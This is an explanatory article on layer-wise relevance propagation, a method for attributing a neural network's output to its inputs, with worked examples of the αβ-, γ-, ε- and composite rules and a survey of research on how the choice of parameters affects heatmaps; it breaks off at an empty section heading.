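# Choosing parameters for layer-wise relevance propagation when no correct heatmap is known

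## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and why its heatmaps cannot be checked directly

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single outputs of a neural network. When a network classifies a photograph as a rooster, LRP divides the network's score for "rooster" among the pixels. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. LRP is one of many attribution methods, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a measurement) for its part in a model's output. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Researchers still use it, and no longer only on images. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) covers LRP for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and *Explainable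 AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies it to the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations from atmospheric science.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has adjustable parameters, so two users with the same network and photograph can get different heatmaps, and they have no correct heatmap to compare them with. This is partly because of LRP's arithmetic and partly because of what "contribution" means.

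### Neurons, layers and logits

A neural network is a calculation made of many similar steps, called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the network's outputs fit, after which the weights and biases stay fixed.

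The function at the end of the step is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. In symbols, the activation of neuron k is

aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j one step earlier, wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from j to k, and bₖ is the bias. The product aⱼwⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. ReLU activations are never negative, so between such neurons the sign of the weight decides the sign of the contribution. A positive weight pushes neuron k up and a negative weight holds it down.

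The neurons of a network are arranged in layers. The lowest layer is the input, which for a colour photograph is three numbers per pixel, and each higher layer computes its activations from the layer below. The top layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. That neuron's raw score, before a final function turns the scores into probabilities, is called the class's logit. Networks can be large. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 16 layers and 138 million weights.

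### The backward pass

LRP works backwards through this calculation. The user picks one logit to explain, usually that of the predicted class. LRP sets the relevance of that output neuron equal to the logit and that of all other output neurons to zero. It then divides the relevance among the neurons of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. A neuron in the lower layer usually feeds several neurons above it, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. LRP repeats this division layer by layer down to the input. For a colour image, the user adds up the relevance values of each pixel's three colour channels and draws the result, by convention with red for positive and blue for negative relevance.

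The basic rule for the division, LRP-0, makes the shares proportional to the signed contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ) Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance that LRP has already computed for neuron k in the upper layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer below. The fraction is j's contribution to k divided by the sum of all contributions to k.

Relevance can be worked out by hand for a small network with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two middle neurons, A and B, one logit, and no biases. Neuron A computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3, neuron B computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1, and the logit is 2A − B = 5. A contributes 6 to the logit and B contributes −1, and these contributions are their relevances. Each neuron's relevance is then split between the inputs in proportion to their contributions to that neuron. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to A, so its relevance of 6 becomes 4 for x₁ and 2 for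 x₂. They contributed 2 and −1 to B, which sum to 1, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 3. The relevance x₂ gets through B is positive because x₂ lowers B, and B lowers the logit.

The relevances sum to 5 in every layer (5 at the logit, 6 − 1 in the middle, and 2 + 3 at the input). This is the conservation principle, which Bach and colleagues made the defining constraint of LRP. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares it to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters a junction must also leave it, so the same holds for the whole circuit. Samek and colleagues include the bias in the denominator of LRP-0, so the bias takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the pixels, and conservation holds only approximately at the input.

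Because relevance is conserved, positive and negative relevance add up to the class score, so positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Conservation also exposes a weakness of LRP-0. If a neuron receives contributions of 101 and −100, which sum to 1, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 101 and −100. The adjustable rules exist partly to limit such extreme shares.

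### LRP-0 as gradient times input

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when that input changes slightly. In the small network above, the logit equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ when both neurons are active, so the gradients are 1 and 3. Multiplying these by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives 2 and 3, which are the LRP-0 relevances.

In every ReLU network, LRP-0 relevance at the input layer equals the input times the gradient, provided that the denominator in LRP-0 is the full sum that enters the ReLU, including the bias. The relevance of each neuron can be written as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ, with a factor of 1 at the logit. An active ReLU neuron passes its sum on unchanged, so its activation equals the denominator in LRP-0 and the two cancel. This leaves cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, summed over the active neurons only. Backpropagation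 uses the same recursion to compute gradients, so the factor cⱼ at each input is the gradient of the logit with respect to that input.

Two groups proved this equality in 2016. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues derived it again in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), as a special case of a more general result that also covers networks without ReLUs. The equality is useful in practice because, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out, computing gradient times input involves no division, so it needs no safeguard against denominators near zero.

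It also shows that LRP-0 computes a well-understood quantity, though that quantity may not be a good explanation. In deep networks the gradient can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and Samek and colleagues advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers, because its heatmaps otherwise become noisy. The adjustable rules are less closely tied to the gradient, so their relevance scores need some other justification.

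### Why a fully known network has no known heatmap

Inspecting the network cannot establish whether a heatmap is correct, because "How much did this pixel contribute?" has several reasonable meanings, and they give different numbers even for one neuron. Anyone with the network file can read every weight, compute every activation and rerun the network on any altered input, but they still need to choose a definition of contribution.

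The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) outputs 2 when both inputs equal 2. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to max(0, 0 + 2 − 2) = 0, so each input contributes 2 when contribution is measured by deletion. These contributions add up to 4, twice the output. If the shares must sum to the output, each input gets 1, since the inputs play identical roles. Both calculations are correct. Deletion measures how much output is lost when one input is removed and the other stays. Neither input produces any output alone, so deletion attributes the whole loss to each of them, while the equal split counts the output once and divides it between them.

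Scores of 2 and 2 look the same as scores of 1 and 1 when shown as colours, but only because the inputs are symmetric in that example. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 3 and deletion gives scores of 3 and 2. The Shapley value, one principled way to share out the total, is calculated by adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much each adds to the output, and averaging over the two possible orders. It gives scores of 2 and 1. x₁ therefore matters one and a half times as much as x₂ by deletion, and twice as much by the Shapley value.

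LRP-0 does not settle which of the two definitions to use, because its result matches one or the other depending on whether its denominator includes the bias. If the denominator contains only the two contributions, as in the introductory formula of Bach and colleagues, then in the neuron with both inputs at 2, each input gets a relevance of 1. If the denominator also contains the bias of −2, each input gets a relevance of 2 and the bias absorbs the remaining −2.

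Deletion at least refers to something the network does, but researchers would have to agree on what counts as a deletion before they could use it as a standard. When both inputs are 2, replacing x₁ with 1 instead of 0 lowers the output by 1 instead of 2. For images, the size of the deleted region also matters. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a single photograph with grey squares of different sizes and recorded how the same network's output changed. Only the larger squares produced a heatmap concentrated on the main subject.

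Conservation alone does not determine how much relevance each input receives. Bach and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier. In a numerical version of their example, two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2. One can assign them relevances of 3 and −1, or divide the output in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to 2 and so satisfy conservation, but the input that lowered the output has negative relevance in the first pair and positive relevance in the second. Bach and colleagues found the signed version more plausible for many classification problems, but they defined LRP by a set of constraints, which different algorithms with different results can satisfy.

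Later work has not produced the missing definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They call the question of which of two attributions is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on the properties one wants an attribution to have. They cite a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. They also cite a 2022 comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings and 0 means no relation). An ordinary trained network therefore comes with no reference heatmap to check others against. Heatmaps can still differ in quality, because a method can be wrong by its own definition and some definitions suit a given purpose far better than others.

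### Faithfulness and plausibility

People still feel that they can tell good heatmaps from bad ones by looking. They are mostly judging plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches what a person expects to see. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computes. Samek and colleagues mention a case where the two differ. An analysis in 2016 showed that a prize-winning image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared in the horse pictures. The faithful heatmap looked odd because it put the relevance on the tag, and a heatmap that highlighted the horse would have looked right but been misleading.

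In that example, a person can draw a box around the horse, and a researcher can add up the relevance inside and outside it. This is a sensible way to estimate how much a model relies on the background, but the box is ground truth only for where the horse is, not for which pixels the model uses. If much of the relevance falls outside the box, the LRP parameters may be poor or the network may really be using the background, and the researcher cannot tell which from the box.

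Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) make a related point with a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A heatmap that marks the whole digit and nothing else locates it perfectly but is of little use as an explanation, since many of the same strokes occur in an 8 or a 9. The empty space on the left of the 3 partly distinguishes it from those digits, which have a stroke there. Relevance on that blank space looks like an error to anyone who expects the heatmap to trace the ink. A classifier that never saw a 3 in training could not have learned to use the gap, so the right heatmap for the same image also depends on the network.

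The same authors report that, in their experience, heatmaps become more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate. A plausible heatmap is therefore some evidence that the classifier is working properly, but they add that nothing guarantees a match between human and classifier explanations. An explanation is most needed in the cases where the two don't match, such as the copyright tag.

The builder of a classifier can try several settings and keep the one that labels the most test images correctly, because people have already labelled those images. Someone choosing LRP parameters has no such labels for the heatmaps of an ordinary trained network, since only specially built test cases come with known answers. The user still has to decide how much weight to give negative contributions and how strongly to damp unstable ones, and each decision changes the heatmap.

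## What the α, β, γ and ε parameters do to a heatmap

Every LRP parameter acts at the same point, where LRP divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. One neuron is therefore enough to see what each parameter does. Suppose that a neuron without a bias receives contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which sum to 4, and that its relevance is also 4. LRP-0 returns the contributions themselves as shares. The other rules divide the same relevance as follows:

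| Rule and setting | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Sum of shares | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| α1β0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| α = 1.5, β = 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| α2β1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| γ = 0.25 | 2.86 | 1.90 | −0.76 | 4 | 5.52 |
| γ = 1 | 2.67 | 1.78 | −0.44 | 4 | 4.89 |
| ε = 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
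| Flat rule | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |

### The αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues introduced the αβ-rule together with LRP itself. It separates a neuron's positive contributions from its negative ones and divides relevance within each group:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ ) Rₖ

The superscript + keeps a positive contribution and replaces a negative one with zero, and the superscript − does the reverse. The fractions in each group add up to 1, so the positive contributions share αRₖ and the negative ones share −βRₖ, which Montavon and colleagues call "counter-relevance". The constraint α − β = 1 makes the two amounts add up to Rₖ and leaves one free parameter, so *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses 1 + β in place of α. Other papers, such as *Towards Best Practice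 in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), put a plus sign before the second term and require α + β = 1, so α2β1 has β = −1 in their notation.

With β = 0, the two inputs with positive contributions receive the relevance of 4 in the ratio 3 to 2, and the third input, whose contribution is negative, receives none. In general, the three shares are 2.4(1 + β), 1.6(1 + β) and −4β. Raising β increases both positive shares by the same percentage and lowers the third input's share by the total amount they gain.

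Setting β to 0 hides negative contributions, but setting it to 1 does not show their actual size. At β = 1, the input that contributed −1 appears as −4, because the amount −βRₖ depends on β and the neuron's relevance, not on the size of the negative contributions. If that input had contributed −0.01, the sum and the relevance would both be 4.99, and α2β1 would give it −4.99. The rule can also understate a negative contribution. Contributions of 3, 2 and −4 sum to 1, and with a relevance of 1, α2β1 gives the last input only −1.

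Each neuron with contributions of both signs has a value of β that reproduces LRP-0 there, equal to the total size of its negative contributions divided by the net sum. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) derive this value in the preprint *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. It is 0.25 for the neuron with 3, 2 and −1, and 4 for the neuron with 3, 2 and −4. A single β for the whole network cannot match both, so it overstates inhibition at some neurons and understates it at others.

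With β = 0, every share has the same sign as the relevance it came from, so applying α1β0 in every layer gives the whole heatmap the sign of the logit. This is harmless for a confident prediction with a positive logit. But Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that if the logit is negative, the signs of all the scores can flip, and inputs that supported the class then appear as evidence against it.

Without the condition β ≥ 0, an input that inhibits a neuron can receive positive relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri also experiment with weights that correspond to a β between −1 and 0, varying them with each neuron's activation. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, the example neuron's shares are 1.2, 0.8 and +2, so the inhibiting input gets the most positive relevance. An all-positive heatmap may therefore come from a rule that ignores inhibition or from one that treats it as support.

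### Growth, cancellation and sharper heatmaps

At a neuron with contributions of both signs, the αβ-rule turns a relevance of R into αR and −βR. Ignoring signs, the total relevance grows by a factor of α + β, or 1 + 2β. This factor is 3 at β = 1, so the α2β1 shares in the table add up to 12 without their signs. The growth compounds from layer to layer. Gibaru and Nyiri prove an upper bound that amounts to (1 + 2β)ᴸ times the output for L layers, or 59,049 times the output for ten layers at β = 1. Conservation does not prevent this growth because the extra positive and negative relevance sum to zero.

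Most of the growth can disappear again because an input usually feeds several neurons and adds up what it receives from them. Suppose that two neurons, each with a relevance of 4, share three inputs. x₁ contributes 3 to both neurons. x₂ contributes 2 to the first and −1 to the second, and x₃ does the opposite. The results are:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| α1β0 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
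| α2β1 | 9.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Under α2β1, the absolute values of the separate shares sum to 24, three times the total relevance of 8. When the shares are first added up within each input, positive and negative shares partly cancel, and the absolute values of the results sum to 11.2.

The same arithmetic may explain an effect that users of the rule had observed. Binder and colleagues wrote that β = 1 leads to "sharper heatmaps", and Montavon and colleagues that a non-zero β has a "sparsifying effect" in image classification. The latter recommend α2β1 when α1β0 heatmaps look too diffuse. Under α1β0 nothing cancels, so an input keeps all the relevance it receives from the neurons it supports, even if it inhibits a neighbouring one. Under α2β1 such mixed inputs lose most of their relevance, while inputs that only support neurons gain relevance. In the example, x₁ has three times the relevance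 of x₂ under α1β0 and twelve times as much, ignoring sign, under α2β1. Software that scales colours to the largest value will then draw x₂ and x₃ very faintly.

The sharper α2β1 heatmap is no closer to the signed contributions, though. It marks x₂ and x₃ as weak evidence against the output, although each makes a net contribution of +1. It is also sharper only in relative terms, since Binder and colleagues found the heatmaps for β = 0 and β = 1 both fairly smooth.

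How much of the growth remains depends on the network. In 2017 Montavon and colleagues reported that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Compounding growth may be one reason. Gibaru and Nyiri have since measured the effect on two other classifiers, using a repaired version of α2β1 described below. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network from 2022, the absolute relevances of the inputs summed to a median of 21 times the output over 200 photographs. The signed relevances still summed to the output, so there were about 11 units of positive relevance and 10 of negative for each unit of output. One region of such a heatmap can have more relevance than the entire logit, so its score can't be read as a percentage of the prediction.

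On the older VGG-16, the growth largely cancelled out. Negative relevance made up 20% of the pixel heatmap on average, less than the third that α2β1 produces at a single neuron. The heatmaps were also stable. When Gibaru and Nyiri added a minute amount of noise to 40 photographs, the α2β1 heatmaps changed by 0.073%, compared with 0.06% for α1β0 and 1.5% for LRP-0.

### The γ-rule

The γ-rule also favours positive contributions, but it does so by enlarging the positive weights before dividing the relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) write it out in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*:

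Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) ) Rₖ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1 and non-negative activations, the contributions 3, 2 and −1 become 6, 4 and −1. They sum to 9, so the shares of the relevance are 6/9, 4/9 and −1/9.

The rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches α1β0 as γ grows. Suppose a neuron's positive contributions sum to P and its negative ones to −N. An input with positive contribution z then gets the fraction (1 + γ)z / ((1 + γ)P − N) of the relevance, which equals z / (P − N/(1 + γ)). As γ grows, N/(1 + γ) shrinks towards zero, so the fraction approaches z/P, the α1β0 share. The shares of negative contributions vanish because those contributions stay the same size while the denominator grows. At γ = 9, the third input in the example gets only −0.08.

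Between these two ends, the γ-rule treats inhibition differently from the αβ-rule. An input's negative share stays proportional to its contribution, and at an active neuron without a bias it is never larger in magnitude than under LRP-0. The input that contributed −0.01 gets −0.005 at γ = 1, compared with −4.99 under α2β1.

The γ-rule also limits growth. At an active neuron without a bias, P is larger than N, so the absolute values of the shares add up to less than 1 + 2/γ times the relevance. For γ = 1 this ceiling is 3, the same as the growth factor of α2β1. But α2β1 reaches that factor at every neuron with contributions of both signs, while the γ-rule comes near it only where the contributions almost cancel. In the example, the γ-rule's factor is about 1.2. For the neuron with contributions of 101 and −100 and a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives shares of 101 and −100, and γ = 1 reduces them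 to 1.98 and −0.98.

All this assumes that the activations below the neuron are not negative. The αβ-rule as given above separates inputs by the sign of their contribution, but the γ-rule separates them by the sign of the weight. A negative activation times a positive weight is a negative contribution, and γ enlarges it along with the others. If all three weights in the example were positive and the −1 came from a negative activation, γ would have no effect, because the contributions would stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : −1. ReLU activations are never negative, but pixel values often are after the usual preprocessing, and so are some activations in networks that use smoother functions than the ReLU.

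### The ε-rule

The ε-rule leaves the contributions alone and enlarges the denominator. With zₖ for the sum of the contributions to neuron k, it reads

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) ) Rₖ

The sign function ensures that ε moves the denominator away from zero, whether the denominator is positive or negative. For the example neuron, ε = 1 raises the denominator from 4 to 5, which reduces every share by a fifth. The shares then sum to 3.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes to no input. LRP practitioners say that the rule has absorbed it. The two positive shares happen to equal those under α1β0, but the negative share remains.

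ε shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so it changes how much the neuron counts relative to others but not the balance between its positive and negative contributions. With ε = 1, a neuron whose contributions sum to 100 loses about 1% of its relevance, and one whose contributions sum to 0.1 loses 91%. The rule treats a small sum the same whether the contributions were weak or nearly cancelled. Binder and colleagues, who tried values from 0.01 to 100, describe a large ε as smoothing out small contributions.

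The effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the sums, which differs between networks and between layers. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016, last updated 2019), a guide to programming LRP, therefore sets ε to a fraction of the root mean square of the sums in the layer. If ε is reported without such a scale, readers can tell little about how strong the damping was. The guide also leaves out the sign function and always adds a positive ε. This makes no difference at active ReLU neurons, where the sums are positive, but where a sum is negative, the added ε may bring the denominator closer to zero.

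ε is less suited than γ to reducing extreme shares because it also reduces the total relevance a neuron passes on. In the neuron with contributions of 101 and −100, ε = 1 halves the shares to 50.5 and −50. Reducing them to a magnitude of about 2 would require an ε near 50, and the neuron would then pass on only 2% of its relevance.

Nyiri and Gibaru object to tuning such parameters, or mixing rules, for each dataset. They propose a parameter-free rule that multiplies each contribution by the neuron's relevance and divides by the number of inputs. This removes the small denominators, but they say conservation then holds only up to a multiplicative factor.

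### When the αβ-rule fails to conserve relevance

The αβ-rule conserves relevance only if every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the LRP literature leaves this condition implicit, and they stated the conservation law without it in a paper a year earlier. If a neuron has only positive contributions, the second fraction in the rule is 0/0. Programs drop this term or add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same result. The positive contributions still share αRₖ, but no negative term offsets the surplus, so under α2β1 the neuron passes down twice the relevance it received.

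In Gibaru and Nyiri's counterexample, an output of 6 is the sum of 8 from a hidden neuron and −2 directly from an input x₁. α2β1 gives the hidden neuron a relevance of 12 and x₁ a relevance of −6. The hidden neuron receives contributions of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and 1 from a bias, which they count as a further input. None of these is negative, so the rule doubles the neuron's relevance to 24 and divides it into 12, 6 and 6. Adding the earlier −6 leaves x₁ with 6, the same as x₂ and the bias, so the relevances of the inputs add up to 18 instead of 6.

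The repair applies to each neuron separately. If a neuron has only positive or only negative contributions, they receive all of its relevance, whatever α and β are. The hidden neuron then passes on its 12 as 6, 3 and 3, and the inputs end up with 0, 3 and 3. The total is correct again, but x₁ now gets no relevance instead of an equal share.

The repaired scores are not necessarily better in other respects. LRP-0 gives each of the three inputs a score of 2, in the same proportions as the faulty calculation. That agreement is a coincidence of these numbers, but it illustrates that a correct total does not guarantee correct individual shares.

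The failure is not always visible in the heatmap. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of neurons with its mean, so all its weights are positive, and unrepaired α2β1 doubles the relevance of every neuron there. This does not change the colours of a rescaled heatmap. The heatmap becomes distorted when only some neurons in a layer lack negative contributions, because the inputs to those neurons then receive too much relevance compared with the rest.

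α1β0 needs only one positive contribution per neuron, and an active ReLU neuron without a positive bias always has one. Newer architectures do not guarantee even that. ConvNeXt-Tiny contains residual sums, which add a block's input to its output, and both terms can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri found that α1β0 lost 45% of the output there (again the median over 200 photographs), and that the repaired version lost none.

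The rule also affects how much relevance goes to the biases instead of the pixels. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases received an average of 16% of the logit under α1β0, 32% under the repaired α2β1 and 92% under LRP-0. The pixels in the LRP-0 heatmaps therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the score that the heatmaps were meant to explain.

### Using different rules in different layers

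Early users of LRP applied one rule throughout the network. By 2019 many had moved to a composite strategy, which uses different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that this practice spread without anyone measuring how well it worked, and they set out to measure it.

The choice of rule depends on the structure of image classifiers such as VGG-16. These begin with convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and end with a few fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. The two versions in the following table differ only in the middle layers of the network. The second is the setting for VGG-16 in Montavon's guide.

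| Layers | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Montavon |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, near the output | LRP-0, or ε-rule with a very small ε | LRP-0 |
| Upper convolutional | αβ-rule, usually α1β0 or α2β1 | ε-rule, ε = 0.25 × root mean square of the sums |
| Lower convolutional | αβ-rule, as above | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| First layer, at the pixels | Flat rule or zB-rule | zB-rule |

Montavon uses the same order of rules for a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, but sets both γ and the factor in ε to 0.1. The guide does not derive either set of values.

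Kohlbrenner and colleagues favor a composite of different rules because using a single rule in every layer causes problems. LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks. The αβ-rule produces clean ones, but it tends to highlight the same areas whichever class the user asks about. A composite keeps both positive and negative contributions near the output, where the network separates the classes, and uses a more stable rule in the many layers below.

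The flat rule ignores weights and activations and divides relevance equally among a neuron's nₖ inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ / nₖ

The flat rule gives each input in the example neuron 1.33, including the one that contributed −1. Near the pixels, the rule acts as a controlled blur because each neuron there receives input from only a small patch. It is unsuitable for a fully connected layer, where it would spread relevance evenly over the entire layer. The number of layers that use the flat rule is also a parameter. Kohlbrenner and colleagues made three heatmaps of one photograph for the class "tiger cat". Without the flat rule, the heatmap highlighted the fur pattern. With the rule in every convolutional and pooling layer, it showed only the general region of the cat. With the rule in the three lowest convolutional layers, the result was between the two.

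The zB-rule makes use of the fact that pixel values have a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₘ (xₘwₘⱼ − lₘwₘⱼ⁺ − hₘwₘⱼ⁻) ) Rⱼ

The numerator is the pixel's contribution minus the lowest contribution it could have made. A pixel that contributes −1 but could have contributed −3 has a numerator of 2. The numerator is never negative, so the first layer introduces no new sign changes. For inputs without fixed limits, Montavon and colleagues list a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢⱼ².

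In a composite, a setting such as α1β0 applies to only some layers, so the heatmap can still contain negative relevance from the layers above. In the small two-input network from the introduction to LRP, neuron A contributes 6 to the logit and neuron B contributes −1, and LRP-0 gives the inputs 2 and 3. With α1β0 in both layers, B gets no relevance, and the inputs get 3.33 and 1.67. With LRP-0 at the top and α1β0 below, B gets a relevance of −1 and passes all of it to x₁, its only positive contributor, so the inputs get 3 and 2. Researchers could label either of the last two calculations "α1β0", but only the one with LRP-0 at the top includes B's inhibiting effect on the logit.

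## Why researchers reduce or remove negative contributions

LRP-0 keeps every negative contribution at its actual size, but few researchers use it throughout a deep image classifier. Those who prefer α1β0, or a rule close to it, usually object to the noise in signed heatmaps. Other reasons for preferring α1β0 are that it has a mathematical derivation, that some users only want to see what supports a class, and that it is convenient. None of these reasons shows that α1β0 heatmaps are faithful.

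### Noise in deep networks

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps when a change to the input switches a neuron on or off. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, as Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. In a deep network, two nearly identical photographs can therefore have very different gradients.

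This effect is known as gradient shattering, after *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), a paper about why deep networks are hard to train. In a standard 50-layer network, the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. In a 50-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections around its layers, neighbouring gradients remained somewhat correlated.

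LRP-0 has the same problem because its relevances equal the gradient times the input. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and many of the terms have opposite signs. Suppose the positive terms for one pixel add up to 50 and the negative terms to −49, while those for its neighbour add up to 49 and −50. The two pixels are almost alike, but one gets a gradient of +1 and the other −1, so the heatmap shows a red dot beside a blue one. α1β0 adds up only the positive contributions, so small differences between neighbouring pixels stay small.

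One can object that the speckle is real because the network itself does the subtracting. Defenders of LRP reply that a network's output is usually reliable even where its gradient is not, a point Sixt and Landgraf quote from a 2019 overview of LRP. On this view, an explanation of a high score should not depend on which tiny linear region the photograph happens to fall into.

That is a good reason to damp contributions that nearly cancel, but a weaker reason to remove all negative contributions. If a neuron's contributions are 3, 2 and −1, they don't nearly cancel, but α1β0 still discards the −1. The argument also depends on the type of network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the ε-rule with a very small ε, which keeps the signs, works well on text, while other rules suit convolutional layers better. A smooth heatmap can also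 be unfaithful to the network. For example, using the flat rule in every layer would give a very smooth heatmap that ignores the network's weights.

### How quickly averaged heatmaps settle

Researchers, especially in medical imaging, sometimes feed a network many altered copies of one image and average the resulting heatmaps. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how many copies the average needs before it settles, which is one way to measure stability.

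Their theoretical argument starts from the range of values that a single score can take. If the relevance at the output is 1, every α1β0 score lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights and the depth of the network. For β > 0 and n layers, they bound the range by

2ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 786,432 for ten layers at β = 1. This bound does not depend on the weights either, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients multiplies together the sizes of the weights in all layers. The range matters because of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, by which the number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows with the square of the range.

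These guarantees are too loose to be very useful in practice, even at β = 0. With 100 copies, the inequality guarantees with 95% probability that an averaged α1β0 score is within about 0.14 of its long-run value. But if the relevances in a 224 by 224 pixel image sum to 1, the average pixel's relevance is only 0.00002.

Binder and colleagues tested three trained networks on 1,000 photographs. They made altered copies of each photograph by adding random noise or by changing its brightness, contrast and colours. For each method, they averaged the heatmaps from two separate sets of copies and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance is small if a method's average heatmap settles after only a few copies.

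The raw distances were hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger for gradient times input than for α1β0. Much of this difference may be due to scale, since the LRP scores sum to a fixed total and the gradient scores do not. Binder and colleagues therefore also rescaled all the averages to the same length. The table below gives the rescaled results for 25 noisy copies per set. Each number is the median distance for gradient times input divided by that for the LRP rule, so numbers above 1 favour LRP.

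| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | γ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer) | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, so gradient times input is the same as LRP-0 for this network, and the first row compares α1β0 and α2β1 with LRP-0 directly. Both were more stable than LRP-0, α1β0 by the larger margin. With changes of brightness and colour instead of noise, the advantage over gradient times input shrank to between 2.3 and 3.0 for α1β0 and to between 0.9 and 1.3 for α2β1, which was hardly more stable than gradient times input.

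The γ-rule did worse than gradient times input on the transformer, with a ratio of 0.8 for noise and 0.4 for brightness and colour. A likely reason is that its denominator can still come close to zero at neurons where negative contributions far outweigh positive ones. The proof for the γ-rule excludes such neurons, but Binder and colleagues did not check whether the networks had any. They tested only γ = 100 and γ = 1000, so their results provide little evidence about values such as 0.25, which Montavon's programming guide recommends for some layers.

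Someone who averages α1β0 heatmaps can therefore expect to need fewer copies, which saves computing time. Binder and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the faster method is better. A heatmap that never changed, for example, would converge immediately. They also think that the bound's independence from the weights explains why LRP heatmaps change little when experimenters randomize a network's weights. This insensitivity is also a drawback, because an explanation should depend on what the network has learned.

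### The deep Taylor derivation of α1β0

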